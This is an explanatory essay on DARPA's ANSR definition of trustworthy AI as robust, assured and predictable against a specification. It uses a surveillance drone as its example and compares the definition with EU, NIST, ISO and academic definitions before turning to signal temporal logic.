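# Trustworthy AI as robustness, assurance and predictability against a specification

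## The definition and the terms it uses

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. Governments, standards bodies and engineers all ask for it and define it differently, some by way of fairness and accountability, others by whether a machine does its job. One of the engineering definitions comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. In DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a call for research proposals dated 1 June 2022, a system is trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

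- it is "robust to domain-informed and adversarial perturbations";
- it has behind it an "assurance framework that creates and analyzes heterogenous evidence towards safety and risk assessments";
- it is "predictable with respect to some specification and models of 'fitness'".

The programme's web page, DARPA's *ANSR*, uses the same wording but omits the quotation marks around "fitness". Nearly every word in the three conditions is a technical term, and the terms are easier to follow with a machine as an example.

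### A drone over a town

DARPA built the programme around one mission. A drone flies over a dense, busy town with no pilot and produces a common operating picture, the military's term for an up-to-date account of who and what is where. Soldiers now do this by going in person or by watching video from a drone that someone steers. Under DARPA's plan, a soldier would only mark the area to search. The drone would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that includes weapons, and a human would supervise its use. DARPA therefore wanted strong guarantees about both collisions and mission performance.

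*NEUSIS* (2024) simulates a version of the task. The drone has a colour camera, a depth camera and GPS. It receives descriptions of vehicles, such as "red SUV", and the probability of finding each one in various parts of the town. It has five minutes to identify as many as it can without entering keep-out zones. *Shrinking POMCP* (2024) uses two percentages to measure the result of a mission of the same kind. Completeness is the share of all the target information that the drone reported correctly, and accuracy is the share of its reports that were correct.

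The drone picks out a red SUV in a camera image using a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers train the network instead of writing a rule for what an SUV looks like. They gather training data, in this case thousands of images labelled with the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights little by little to bring the network's answers closer to the right ones. DARPA likened this to climbing a hill whose height represents the fit to the data. The top of the hill is the best fit to those images, but reaching it does not show what produced them, and DARPA argued that the network therefore cannot generalise beyond the range of its training data. If every image showed a sunny day, for example, the network may have come to rely on the hard shadow under a car, and nobody will notice until the drone flies under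 cloud.

In the older, symbolic approach to building such a machine, programmers write explicit rules, maps and equations of motion. This approach works well for rules such as "do not cross this line", and engineers can analyse the program before the machine flies. It fails on camera images and on situations that the rule-writers never thought of. DARPA pointed to Cyc as an example, a store of common-sense knowledge with tens of millions of rules that still falls short for many real tasks. A neuro-symbolic system, the kind that ANSR funds, combines trained networks with explicit rules, logic or models.

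### Robust, assured, predictable

A perturbation is a change to a system's input or surroundings relative to a baseline case. Domain-informed perturbations come from knowledge of what can vary where the system works. For the drone, these include fog, dusk, heavier traffic and a lorry parked in front of the SUV. An adversarial perturbation is one that somebody picks, within stated limits, to make the system fail, such as a pattern painted on the SUV's roof that leads the network to label it a van. The limits are needed because some changes make the task impossible, such as the owner driving the SUV out of town. Robustness means that the drone keeps behaving acceptably under every perturbation in a stated set, or under a stated share of them, so a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies the set.

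An assurance framework is a method for gathering evidence about a system and arguing from it. The evidence is heterogeneous because no single kind covers the whole drone. A mathematical proof might establish that the route planner never outputs a path through a keep-out zone, but the proof assumes that the GPS position is right. Ten thousand simulated flights can test the camera and planner together, but the results depend on simulated fog looking like real fog. An assurance case organizes this evidence into a structured argument for a claim, such as that the drone will stay out of the zones in daylight. DARPA also wanted an estimate of the risk in whatever the argument doesn't cover.

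A specification is a precise statement of what behaviour is acceptable, against which someone can check a system. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) gives a sense of the range: a specification can express safety (never enter an unsafe state), performance (reach a desired state within a given time) or reliability (from given starting conditions, always reach a target). The drone's main prohibition takes one line. If p(t) is its position after t seconds and K is the union of the keep-out zones, then

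p(t) ∉ K for every t from 0 to 300.

Engineers can check this against a flight log, and with a good model of the drone they can try to prove it in advance. "Every vehicle reported as a red SUV is a red SUV" is harder to check, even though it looks just as simple, because no formula defines what a red SUV looks like in pixels. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* describes requirements on deep neural networks as "notoriously difficult to check".

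Behaviour can only pass or fail a specification. A drone that hovers over its launch point for five minutes can land without breaking any prohibition, but it will have found nothing. A fitness model measures how well behaviour serves its purpose, and the obvious candidates for measures here are completeness and accuracy. Both are needed, because a drone that reported every parked car as a target would do well on completeness and badly on accuracy. DARPA's technical description does not define "fitness", so reading it as a mission score is an interpretation, though a fairly safe one because DARPA named completeness and accuracy among the programme's metrics.

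Predictability is how well one can tell in advance whether the system will meet its specification. It is different from performing well. If a drone always fails in fog, its operators can ground it on foggy days. A drone that fails on one flight in twenty, for no reason anyone can find, may fail less often overall but be much harder to plan around.

### Why DARPA wanted a new definition

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, raised this worry before ANSR. Its 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy*, which DARPA cited in its call, listed obstacles to trust in autonomous systems, including machines that cannot detect when they are operating outside their design assumptions, and machines that change as they learn, so that the tests they passed no longer cover their behavior. The board also observed that few commercial systems face an opponent trying to defeat them, whereas military systems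 must expect one.

An earlier DARPA programme, *Assured Autonomy*, addressed part of this. On the programme page, DARPA called widely used machine-learning techniques "inherently unpredictable" and noted that existing safety standards assume a system stops learning once it enters service. The programme proposed continual assurance, in which engineers make a provisional safety case at design time, then monitor and update it while the system operates. By 2022 DARPA credited the programme with tools that explore a system's behaviour through proof and simulation, monitors that detect when a learned component receives unexpected inputs, recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases.

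Engineers had become better at finding faults, but repairing them was harder. In an ordinary program, a fault usually sits in particular lines that a programmer can rewrite. In a network, the behaviour is spread over all the weights, so engineers add training data and train again, which DARPA wrote is "not guaranteed to eliminate defects". Retraining can also change other behaviour. For example, foggy images added to fix one failure can change the network's answers at dusk.

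Published work fits that description. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) examines an experimental Boeing system in which a network keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline. The researchers searched a flight simulator for conditions that made the aircraft stray, then retrained the network on what they found. Retraining eliminated "several failure cases" and improved performance overall, but this is still far from a guarantee. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that repeatedly retrains a system on the corrections made by a safety controller. In the simplest version, the rounds of retraining may run out while the controller is still intervening, and the researchers count such a repair as only partly successful.

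If engineers cannot remove a defect, they can add a safeguard against it. The usual arrangement, known as Simplex, pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, cautious one, and a monitor switches to the cautious one when danger is near. DARPA accepted that this "ensures operational safety" but objected that "frequent invocations of fallback recovery" ruin the mission. If the drone climbs and hovers each time fog makes its network unreliable, it avoids collisions and forbidden zones but does not finish within the five minutes.

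How much a fallback reduces performance depends on how often it triggers, as the trials in *SOTER* (2018) show. A simulated surveillance drone covered a set route in 10 seconds under an unproven flight controller that could hit obstacles, in 14 seconds with a monitor and fallback, and in 24 seconds under the safe controller alone. If those ratios carried over to the five-minute search, the drone would cover about 70 per cent of the ground with the monitor and fallback, and about 40 per cent under the safe controller alone. Over 104 simulated hours, however, the fallback averted a potential failure only 109 times, and the unproven controllers flew for more than 96 per cent of the time. A fallback that rarely triggers has little effect on performance, so DARPA's complaint applies to networks brittle enough to trigger it constantly. DARPA conceded a little too much on safety, though, because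 the drone crashed 34 times when the safe controller did not start running soon enough after the monitor had switched to it. The developers expected a real-time operating system to fix this.

A monitor that raises fewer false alarms will tend to miss more real dangers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), which covers a network that flies a wingman aircraft, requires that the monitor "only activate when necessary" and leaves designers to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error.

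A monitor can also check the wrong thing. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands to skip a required checkpoint, cut through a restricted area or waste the fuel budget, none of which necessarily causes a collision. Over 108 runs per method, the car completed its mission in 44 per cent of runs with no monitor and in 44 per cent with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety. A collision-avoidance method stepped in about 50 times a run and reached 40 per cent, a difference from no monitor that is within the margin of error. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still achievable stepped in about five times a run and reached 73 per cent. The commands came from a rule-based planner with deliberately added faults, so the experiment does not test DARPA's claim about brittle networks.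 It does support measuring safety and mission success separately, each with its own check, which is a good reason to have a fitness model alongside the specification.

DARPA thought the problem was that networks cannot take in background knowledge and that they treat each set of data as unrelated to the rest. A drone with the knowledge that cars keep to roads and do not vanish between two video frames could correct some of its network's mistakes. In 2022 this was a hypothesis supported by a few early results. DARPA has kept to the same general approach since then. Daigle (2026) reported in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that the agency opened another programme in February 2026 to integrate machine learning tightly with automated reasoning.

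### Trust and the underspecified task

Trust is a person's attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. Either can exist without the other. An operator may believe every report from a drone that confuses vans with SUVs, or switch off one that is nearly always right. The year before ANSR, Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021) urged the defence community to make this distinction, arguing that designers cannot build trust into a machine. Tate calls a system assured when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in a given setting. DARPA's three conditions concern the machine and the evidence about it, not the operator's state of mind.

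DARPA also described trust informally, as confidence in a system's "ability to perform an underspecified task". Alvaro Velasquez, by then the programme's manager, repeated the phrase in DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023). A task is underspecified when the instructions leave out part of what the person wants. For example, a soldier who tells a drone to "find the red SUV" presumably does not want it to hover at a bedroom window for a better angle, or to follow the car so closely that the driver notices, but has not written down either. This account of trust fits poorly with the definition, which ties predictability to a specification and so gives no way to check the drone's behaviour in situations the specification does not cover.

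A closer reading resolves some of the tension. DARPA asked for "some specification", which need not be a complete one, and it expected specifications to change with the mission. A fitness model can also grade behaviour that the specification merely allows. One might add that an operator who sees the drone keep every written rule will trust it to keep the unwritten ones too, as people do with new colleagues. That inference is weak for a neural network, because the original problem was that good behaviour on familiar cases did not carry over to unfamiliar ones. A drone could meet all three conditions against a specification that leaves much out and still do something that its operator would have forbidden if anyone had thought of it.

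### How DARPA proposed to measure it

DARPA conceded that trustworthiness is "challenging to quantify" and that measuring it was a research topic in its own right. It proposed to characterise the property along two dimensions:

- the ability to operate with acceptable performance even when events diverge from the planned scenario;
- transparency and predictability in the system's behaviour, which assurance arguments and evidence are to supply.

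DARPA presented these as consistent with its definition, and they roughly are. Acceptable performance away from the plan means robustness, and it is fairly easy to measure. Testers can fly the drone in the baseline town, fly it again with different traffic and types of vehicle, and compare completeness and accuracy. DARPA's target was to keep the loss in performance below 5 per cent.

The definition and the measurement plan match less closely on transparency and predictability. Transparency does not appear in the definition. Predictability is a separate condition in the definition, but the measurement plan treats it as a result of the assurance argument. An argument could therefore be persuasive even if its predictions turn out wrong. Evaluators could check predictability directly by recording before each flight whether they expect the drone to meet its specification, then counting how often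 they were right. DARPA planned to have a separate team act as the enemy and look for conditions that broke the assurance claims, while also working out how trustworthiness should be measured. In 2023 the agency assigned testing and evaluation to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

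## Other definitions of trustworthy AI

DARPA's definition covers very little compared with others in the field. Most published definitions of trustworthy AI list desirable properties, and one European list has 45 properties. A few definitions instead set a test, such as whether the system meets people's expectations or keeps to a stated contract. The choice of definition can determine whether a given drone counts as trustworthy.

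### Lists of properties

Engineers listed the properties of trustworthy computer systems before anyone applied such lists to AI. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, dates the idea to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report from the US National Academies, and to a 2002 memo in which Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that their products had to be trustworthy. By 2020, in her account, the word stood for six overlapping properties of a computer system: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI she added accuracy on new data, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, and the ethical collection and use of data, along with "others, yet to be identified".

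Wing used "robustness" to mean how sensitive a system's output is to a change in its input, which is close to DARPA's meaning. The task determines which changes should not affect the output. A dent in a car's side should not change the answer of a network that detects cars on the road, but it should change the answer of a network that inspects new cars at the factory.

Wing also proposed a way to write such properties down so that engineers could try to prove them. In ordinary software verification, they try to show that

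E, M ⊨ P,

which means that program M, running in environment E, satisfies property P. For a trained model she proposed

D, M ⊨ P,

where D describes the data, including data outside the training set. P might be robustness, privacy or fairness. If D covers only daytime images of the town, a proof about the drone's camera network does not apply at dusk. Wing accepted that nobody may ever manage to formalise some of the properties on her list, such as transparency, and that verification "will be limited to what can be formalized".

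The best-known list is European. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came from an expert group that received more than 500 comments on its first draft. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and each of these is necessary but not sufficient, as The IT Law Wiki notes in its summary. The group then set seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight;
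- technical robustness and safety, including accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability, including audits and a way for people to seek redress.

*Trustworthy AI* (Singh, Vatsa and Ratha, 2021) reproduces the sub-headings of the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which place resilience to attack under the requirement for technical robustness and safety. Most of DARPA's definition fits within that one requirement. In 2020 the expert group turned all seven requirements into a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess their own systems.

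The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar list in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023): a trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Validity and reliability are the base for the rest. The list is part of a risk management procedure for organisations. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure's four functions: govern how the organisation handles risk, map the context, measure the risks and manage them in order of priority.

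Nobody can get a verdict out of a list without deciding how the items combine. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, worked on this for the research programme Confiance.ai. In the strict sense, they argued, trustworthiness is not measurable at all, because there is no reference quantity to compare it with. Assessors can still score each attribute from 0 to 1 and combine the scores:

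u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)).

Here x₁ is the raw result on one attribute, u₁ converts it into a score, and F combines all the scores into one. The choice of F can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one drone scores 0.2 for robustness and 1.0 for both privacy and fairness, while another scores 0.7 for all three. A plain average ranks the first drone higher, by 0.73 to 0.70, but using the lowest score ranks the second higher, by 0.7 to 0.2. Mattioli and colleagues warned that the usual weighted sum assumes the attributes are independent, although they often interact. Their work on combining scores was unfinished when they published.

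DARPA avoided most of this trouble by requiring all its conditions at once, which it could do only because it chose so few. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) reviewed 183 publications and found that technical requirements such as robustness may have established metrics, while human-centred requirements often need judgement about ethics, law and culture. The items that the lists add to DARPA's definition therefore tend to be the hardest to score.

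### Definitions built on a test

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", in the wording that Mattioli and colleagues adopt. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) lists 15 characteristics that ISO associates with trustworthiness, from accountability to usability. Fairness is not one of them, although Rožanec and colleagues think the broader notion of "freedom from risk" partly covers it.

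"Expectations" is broader than "specification" because it includes unwritten wishes, such as the soldier's wish that the drone keep away from bedroom windows. But expectations can conflict. The soldier may want a closer look at a parked car while its owner wants the drone gone, and the definition contains no rule for choosing between them. Verifying an expectation also requires stating it precisely, which turns it into a specification.

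In fault tolerance research, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". To decide particular cases, it adds the criterion that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. A system can meet this criterion without meeting the definition. A drone that will fail once in a million flights meets the criterion from its first day in service, but nobody can justifiably trust it until someone has grounds for believing that figure.

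*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) starts with the user, who trusts a model to keep a particular contract, meaning some stated behaviour, such as coping with noisy images. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can keep it, so it makes little sense to call a model trustworthy without naming a contract. The user's trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. An operator who trusts a drone because of its sleek casing can be right only by luck. Researchers could test whether the operator's trust is warranted by secretly installing a worse network and seeing whether that trust falls.

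A contract in this sense is much like DARPA's specification, but evidence plays a different role. For Jacovi and colleagues, evidence matters because it can connect the operator's trust to what the drone can actually do, but the drone's trustworthiness does not depend on that evidence.

### Trust and reliance

Some philosophers object to the word "trustworthy" itself. Principles into Practice's *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, part of an online resource on military ethics, gives a common definition of trust from psychology, in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's "intentions or behaviour". A drone has behaviour, but it is much less clear that it has intentions.

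Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) by arguing that only trust can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had only relied on him. Mark Ryan drew a similar line for AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), arguing that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotional states and cannot bear responsibility for its actions. He criticised the European expert group's vocabulary because he thought calling a machine trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

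Most of this criticism does not affect DARPA's definition. One could replace "trustworthy" with "worth relying on" without changing its meaning, since a machine can be robust, assured and predictable without having goodwill. Ryan's point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. If the drone leads soldiers to the wrong car, someone must be held responsible, and DARPA's three conditions do not identify that person.

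### Law, defence and engineering practice

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that perform consistently in those respects throughout their lives. It does not set a number for the appropriate level. Robustness in the Act means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which providers may achieve through measures such as backups and fail-safe plans. The Act classes inputs that an attacker has crafted to fool a model under cybersecurity. It would therefore treat fog as a matter of robustness and a deceptive pattern on a car roof as a matter of cybersecurity, while DARPA would count both as robustness.

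Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for many high-risk systems, but the EU has since amended it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

DARPA's drone would be exempt from the duty in any case, because the AI Act excludes military uses, as the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) notes. Experts from industry, universities and defence ministries wrote this white paper as "food for thought", so it has no legal force. An annex defines 45 properties and suggests metrics or evaluation methods for 31 of them.

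DARPA's main terms all have counterparts in the annex. Robustness means keeping the intended level of performance "under any circumstances". No drone could do this, which is a good reason to insist on a stated set of perturbations. Predictability means that stakeholders can make reliable assumptions about the output, but its entry has no reference or metric. The annex also includes "specifiability", the extent to which engineers can describe an AI component correctly and completely in a list of requirements. DARPA assumed there would be a specification to test against, while the European experts treated whether one could be written as something to assess, which is sensible for a network that has to recognise a red SUV.

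*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for the US Department of Defense that relies almost entirely on evidence. The paper comes from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that DARPA chose to evaluate ANSR. It defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risks. A system is assured once the relevant stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the argument for it.

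The framework leaves developers to decide what performance and risk are acceptable for each system. This makes it usable for anything from a drone to a logistics program, but two teams could accept very different levels of risk. Assurance can also lapse, so developers have to assess the system again if someone retrains the network or the drone moves to another kind of town.

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from defence to banking about generative AI in software. The interviewees gave much the same account of a trustworthy system, one close to DARPA's definition: it does its intended job, does it the same way every time, and shows no unintended behaviour. An architect of defence surveillance systems wanted a slight change in the input to produce only a slight change in the output, and no unexpected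 activity such as contact with a secret server. A developer of aviation software raised a problem of predictability more than accuracy: when a system gives the right answer eight times out of ten, users cannot tell which two answers are wrong.

The same people disagreed about how to establish trustworthiness. Some monitor results in service, some rely on staged tests and reviews, some accept a stated margin of error, and some contain the AI component within safeguards. An architect of driver-assistance systems, whose target is one failure in 100 million hours, thought his field lacked the tools to make an assurance case. "We don't have trustworthiness at all," he said, except for very limited uses. The researchers chose their interviewees to be varied rather than representative, and software teams that use generative AI face different problems from a drone's designers. Still, the agreement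 across such different industries is some evidence that DARPA's emphasis on robustness and predictability is not unique to the military.

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | What it applies to | Standard | Who judges | Is evidence part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's ANSR | A system and the assurance framework behind it | A specification and models of fitness | Not stated | Yes |
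| EU expert group (European Commission) | A system and the organisation responsible for it | Law, ethics and seven requirements | Developers and deployers | Partly, through traceability and audits |
| NIST | A system in its context of use | Seven groups of characteristics | The organisation that manages the risk | Not in the list, but measurement is part of the procedure |
| Wing | A model or a larger system, with its data | An open list of properties | Not stated | No, though she recommends proof |
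| ISO | Products, services, technology, data and organisations | Stakeholders' expectations | Anyone able to verify them | Evidence must be obtainable |
| Avizienis and colleagues | The service that a system delivers | Acceptable frequency and severity of failures | Whoever depends on the service | Yes in the definition, no in the criterion |
| Jacovi and colleagues | A model, and separately a person's trust in it | A stated contract | The person who trusts | Only for warranted trust |
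| Baier and Ryan | Relations between people | Goodwill or responsibility | The person who trusts | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk civilian systems | "Appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Providers and regulators | Providers must declare accuracy levels |
| European Defence Agency | A system, its data and its development | 45 properties | Defence ministries and industry | Metrics or methods for 31 properties |
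| Kapusta and colleagues | A system within its defined scope | Intended outcomes without unacceptable risks | Stakeholders who review the argument | Yes |
| Practitioners in Bosch and colleagues | Software in use | What the system is supposed to do, and nothing else | Engineers and users | No, they establish it in different ways |

### Four verdicts on one drone

Suppose that a drone meets all of DARPA's conditions: fog and heavy traffic barely reduce its completeness and accuracy, it stays out of the keep-out zones, its developers can forecast where it will struggle, and a thorough assurance case supports these claims. The specification does not cover filming through upstairs windows, so the drone could still do this while it searches, and the army could keep the recordings for years.

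The drone is not trustworthy under the European guidelines because it fails the requirement on privacy and data governance, and robustness cannot make up for that failure.

Whether the drone is trustworthy under ISO's definition depends on who the stakeholders are. If they are the soldiers and their commanders, the drone meets their expectations, and they can verify this from its test records. But the people behind the windows also have a stake and presumably expect not to appear in a military archive, so the drone fails if they are counted.

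Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the drone is trustworthy with respect to a contract to report vehicles correctly and avoid the keep-out zones, but not with respect to a contract not to film people at home. A resident who trusted it not to film them at home would have been mistaken.

In Kapusta and colleagues' framework, the result depends on a review. They define harm to include undesirable effects on individuals and society, so a reviewer could reject the drone because of the filming. Other reviewers could judge the risk acceptable and approve it. The drone is not assured until somebody accepts the argument, even if it flies well.

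All four verdicts rest on the same facts about the drone.

### Fairness, privacy and accountability

Critics of DARPA's definition can cite the filming drone. DARPA's three conditions omit fairness, privacy and accountability, which are all on Wing's list, the European list and NIST's.

One reply is that engineers can write these requirements into the specification. This works fairly well for privacy. An inspector can check a rule such as "Delete all video within an hour of landing, except frames that show a reported target." The drone would then fail DARPA's test if it kept any other video.

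Fairness is more difficult, because Wing is right that reasonable definitions of it can be incompatible. Suppose a northern and a southern district each have 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are targets in the north and 10 in the south. In both districts the drone finds 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly reports 1 per cent of the other vehicles. This is fair in the sense that its error rates are equal, but its reports are less reliable in the south. In the north it makes 90 correct reports and 9 false ones, so 91 per cent are right. In the south it makes 9 correct reports and about 10 false ones, so fewer than half are right, and soldiers who act on them will stop the wrong person more often than not. A specification can require equal error rates or equally reliable reports, but this drone cannot satisfy both. Somebody has to choose, and DARPA's definition gives no guidance on the choice.

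Accountability does not belong in a specification of the drone's behaviour. The European Defence Agency defines it as being answerable for actions, decisions and performance, and a drone cannot be answerable for anything. Levene and colleagues sort the principles of trustworthy AI into technical ones such as robustness, socio-technical ones such as algorithmic fairness, and social ones such as accountability, and they propose metrics only for the first two groups. On this view, DARPA was right to leave accountability out of a definition that engineers have to test, provided that someone deals with it elsewhere. The EU's AI Act similarly covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15, and data governance, transparency and human oversight in separate articles.

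DARPA's definition allows a specification to protect privacy but does not require it to, and a specification can be wrong in other ways too. An army could meet all the definition's conditions with a short specification that left out inconvenient requirements. Kapusta and colleagues' proposal addresses this by making the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI part of the assurance process. DARPA's omission is reasonable for a research programme that needed something it could measure, but a commander would be unwise to rely on the definition alone when deciding whether to fly a drone over a town.

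### Two identical drones

Another objection is that DARPA's definition can count only one of two identical machines as trustworthy, because it requires an assurance framework. Suppose a factory builds two drones with the same hardware and network weights. One goes to a unit in Texas that has years of test results and an assurance case for it. The other goes to a unit in Alaska that has no records and does not know that the drones are the same. The drones would behave identically in the same conditions, but only the Texas drone has an assurance framework behind it, so only the Texas drone is trustworthy under the definition. It would also stop being trustworthy if the Texas unit lost its only records in a fire. Both results are odd if trustworthiness is a property of the machine.

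Test results mostly concern a design and so cover every copy of it, which removes part of the oddity. The Alaska unit could use the Texas records as soon as it learned that the drones were identical. But the same problem arises with a single drone, because its first tests change only what people know about it.

DARPA's defenders could answer that whether people are justified in relying on something depends on the evidence they have. Someone who drives over an uninspected bridge and arrives safely has been lucky, even if the bridge was sound all along. For a commander, a safe drone is hardly more useful than a dangerous one if nobody has grounds to call it safe. This is a good argument for demanding evidence before anyone uses the drone, but it does not show that the evidence is part of what makes the drone trustworthy.

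DARPA requires the framework to create and analyse evidence "towards safety and risk assessments". Read literally, this condition could be met even if the assessment is that the drone is dangerous. It makes sense only if the evidence has to support the claim that the drone is safe enough.

ISO's wording avoids the problem of the two drones because "in a verifiable way" can describe the machine itself. Identical machines are equally verifiable, no matter who holds the records. DARPA could have required only that evidence be obtainable, but a commander needs someone to have already obtained it.

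Using separate words, "trustworthy" and "assured", is simpler. Tate reserves "assured" for a system that the responsible people have accepted based on evidence, as do Kapusta and colleagues. The two drones are then equally trustworthy, because they are equally robust and predictable, but only the Texas drone is assured. DARPA's definition requires an assurance framework, so it comes closer to describing an assured system than a trustworthy one.

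## Specifying what counts as fit behaviour

Before anyone can call the drone robust or predictable, somebody has to write down what it should do. In software engineering, a requirement describes something people want in the world, such as soldiers knowing where the red SUV is. A specification restates the requirement in terms that testers can observe, such as the distance between the position the drone reports and the SUV's true position. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, call the path from requirement to specification "perilous" because it depends on assumptions about which observable quantities can stand in for the goal.

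### Forms of specification

An input-output constraint covers one component at one step. For the drone's camera network f, it might require f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose pixels all lie within a small distance ε of those in x. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that such a property has a natural mathematical form. For the route planner, a constraint might require every planned path to avoid the keep-out zones, whatever the map and starting point. Constraints like these do not cover what happens over a whole flight, such as whether the drone ever finds the SUV.

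Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so that a formula can describe a sequence of events. Amir Pnueli brought the idea into systems design with linear temporal logic, which treats behaviour as a series of states and ignores how much time passes between them. A formula in this logic can therefore require the drone to report eventually, but not within 300 seconds.

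A reward function gives the system points at each step, and reinforcement learning trains the system to collect as many as it can. A designer might award 100 points for each correct report and deduct 1,000 for a collision. Because the points add up, a flight with 11 correct reports and a collision scores higher than a flight with neither.

A mission score, such as completeness or accuracy, measures the flight as a whole. DARPA also listed timeliness, scan efficiency and the amount of human effort as possible measures. Someone has to set a threshold before a score can separate acceptable flights from unacceptable ones.

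### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) suits machines that move, because its formulas refer to measured quantities and to clock time. A signal is a quantity that varies over time, such as the drone's distance from the nearest obstacle. An STL formula starts from comparisons between signals and fixed numbers, then joins them with "not", "and", "or" and operators for time:

- G[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds ("globally");
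- F[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment from a to b seconds ("finally");
- φ U[a,b] ψ means that ψ becomes true at some moment from a to b seconds, and φ holds until then.

Suppose the drone must always stay at least 5 m from obstacles and must, at some time within 300 seconds, report the SUV's position to within 5 m. Let c be the clearance in metres, and let e be the location error of the report that the drone is sending, which counts as infinite when it is sending none. The specification is

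φ = G[0,300](c ≥ 5) ∧ F[0,300](e ≤ 5).

Engineers can check this formula against a flight log and get a pass or a fail. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler (2010) objected that such an answer discards information. A drone that passes 5.01 m from a wall gets the same verdict as one that stays 50 m away, although a light gust could make the first one fail. Donzé and Maler also pointed out that the numbers in a formula are often guesses, so narrowly passing a 5 m limit is not very reassuring.

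The remedy is to calculate a margin, a number that is positive for a pass and negative for a fail. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) shows that the rules for the margin have the same structure as the rules for pass or fail. "And" becomes a minimum, because a joint requirement is only as secure as its weaker half, and "or" becomes a maximum. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains the time operator "always" as a chain of "ands" over time and "eventually" as a chain of "ors".

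| Formula | When it holds | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| c ≥ 5 | The clearance is at least 5 m | c − 5 |
| e ≤ 5 | The error is at most 5 m | 5 − e |
| not φ | φ fails | Minus the margin of φ |
| φ and ψ | Both hold | The smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | At least one holds | The larger of the two margins |
| always φ | φ holds throughout the interval | The smallest margin of φ in the interval |
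| eventually φ | φ holds at some moment in the interval | The largest margin of φ in the interval |

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the flight log has only four clearance readings, of 12, 9, 6.5 and 8 m, and that the drone's best report placed the SUV 3.2 m from its true position. The margin for clearance is

min(12 − 5, 9 − 5, 6.5 − 5, 8 − 5) = min(7, 4, 1.5, 3) = 1.5.

The margin for the report is 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. The specification joins the two with "and", so its margin is min(1.5, 1.8) = 1.5.

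Suppose that wind and a poor GPS signal together change each clearance, and the error of the best report, by less than 1.5 m. The smallest clearance was 6.5 m, so every clearance stays above 5 m. The error was 3.2 m, so it stays below 4.7 m, and the drone still passes.

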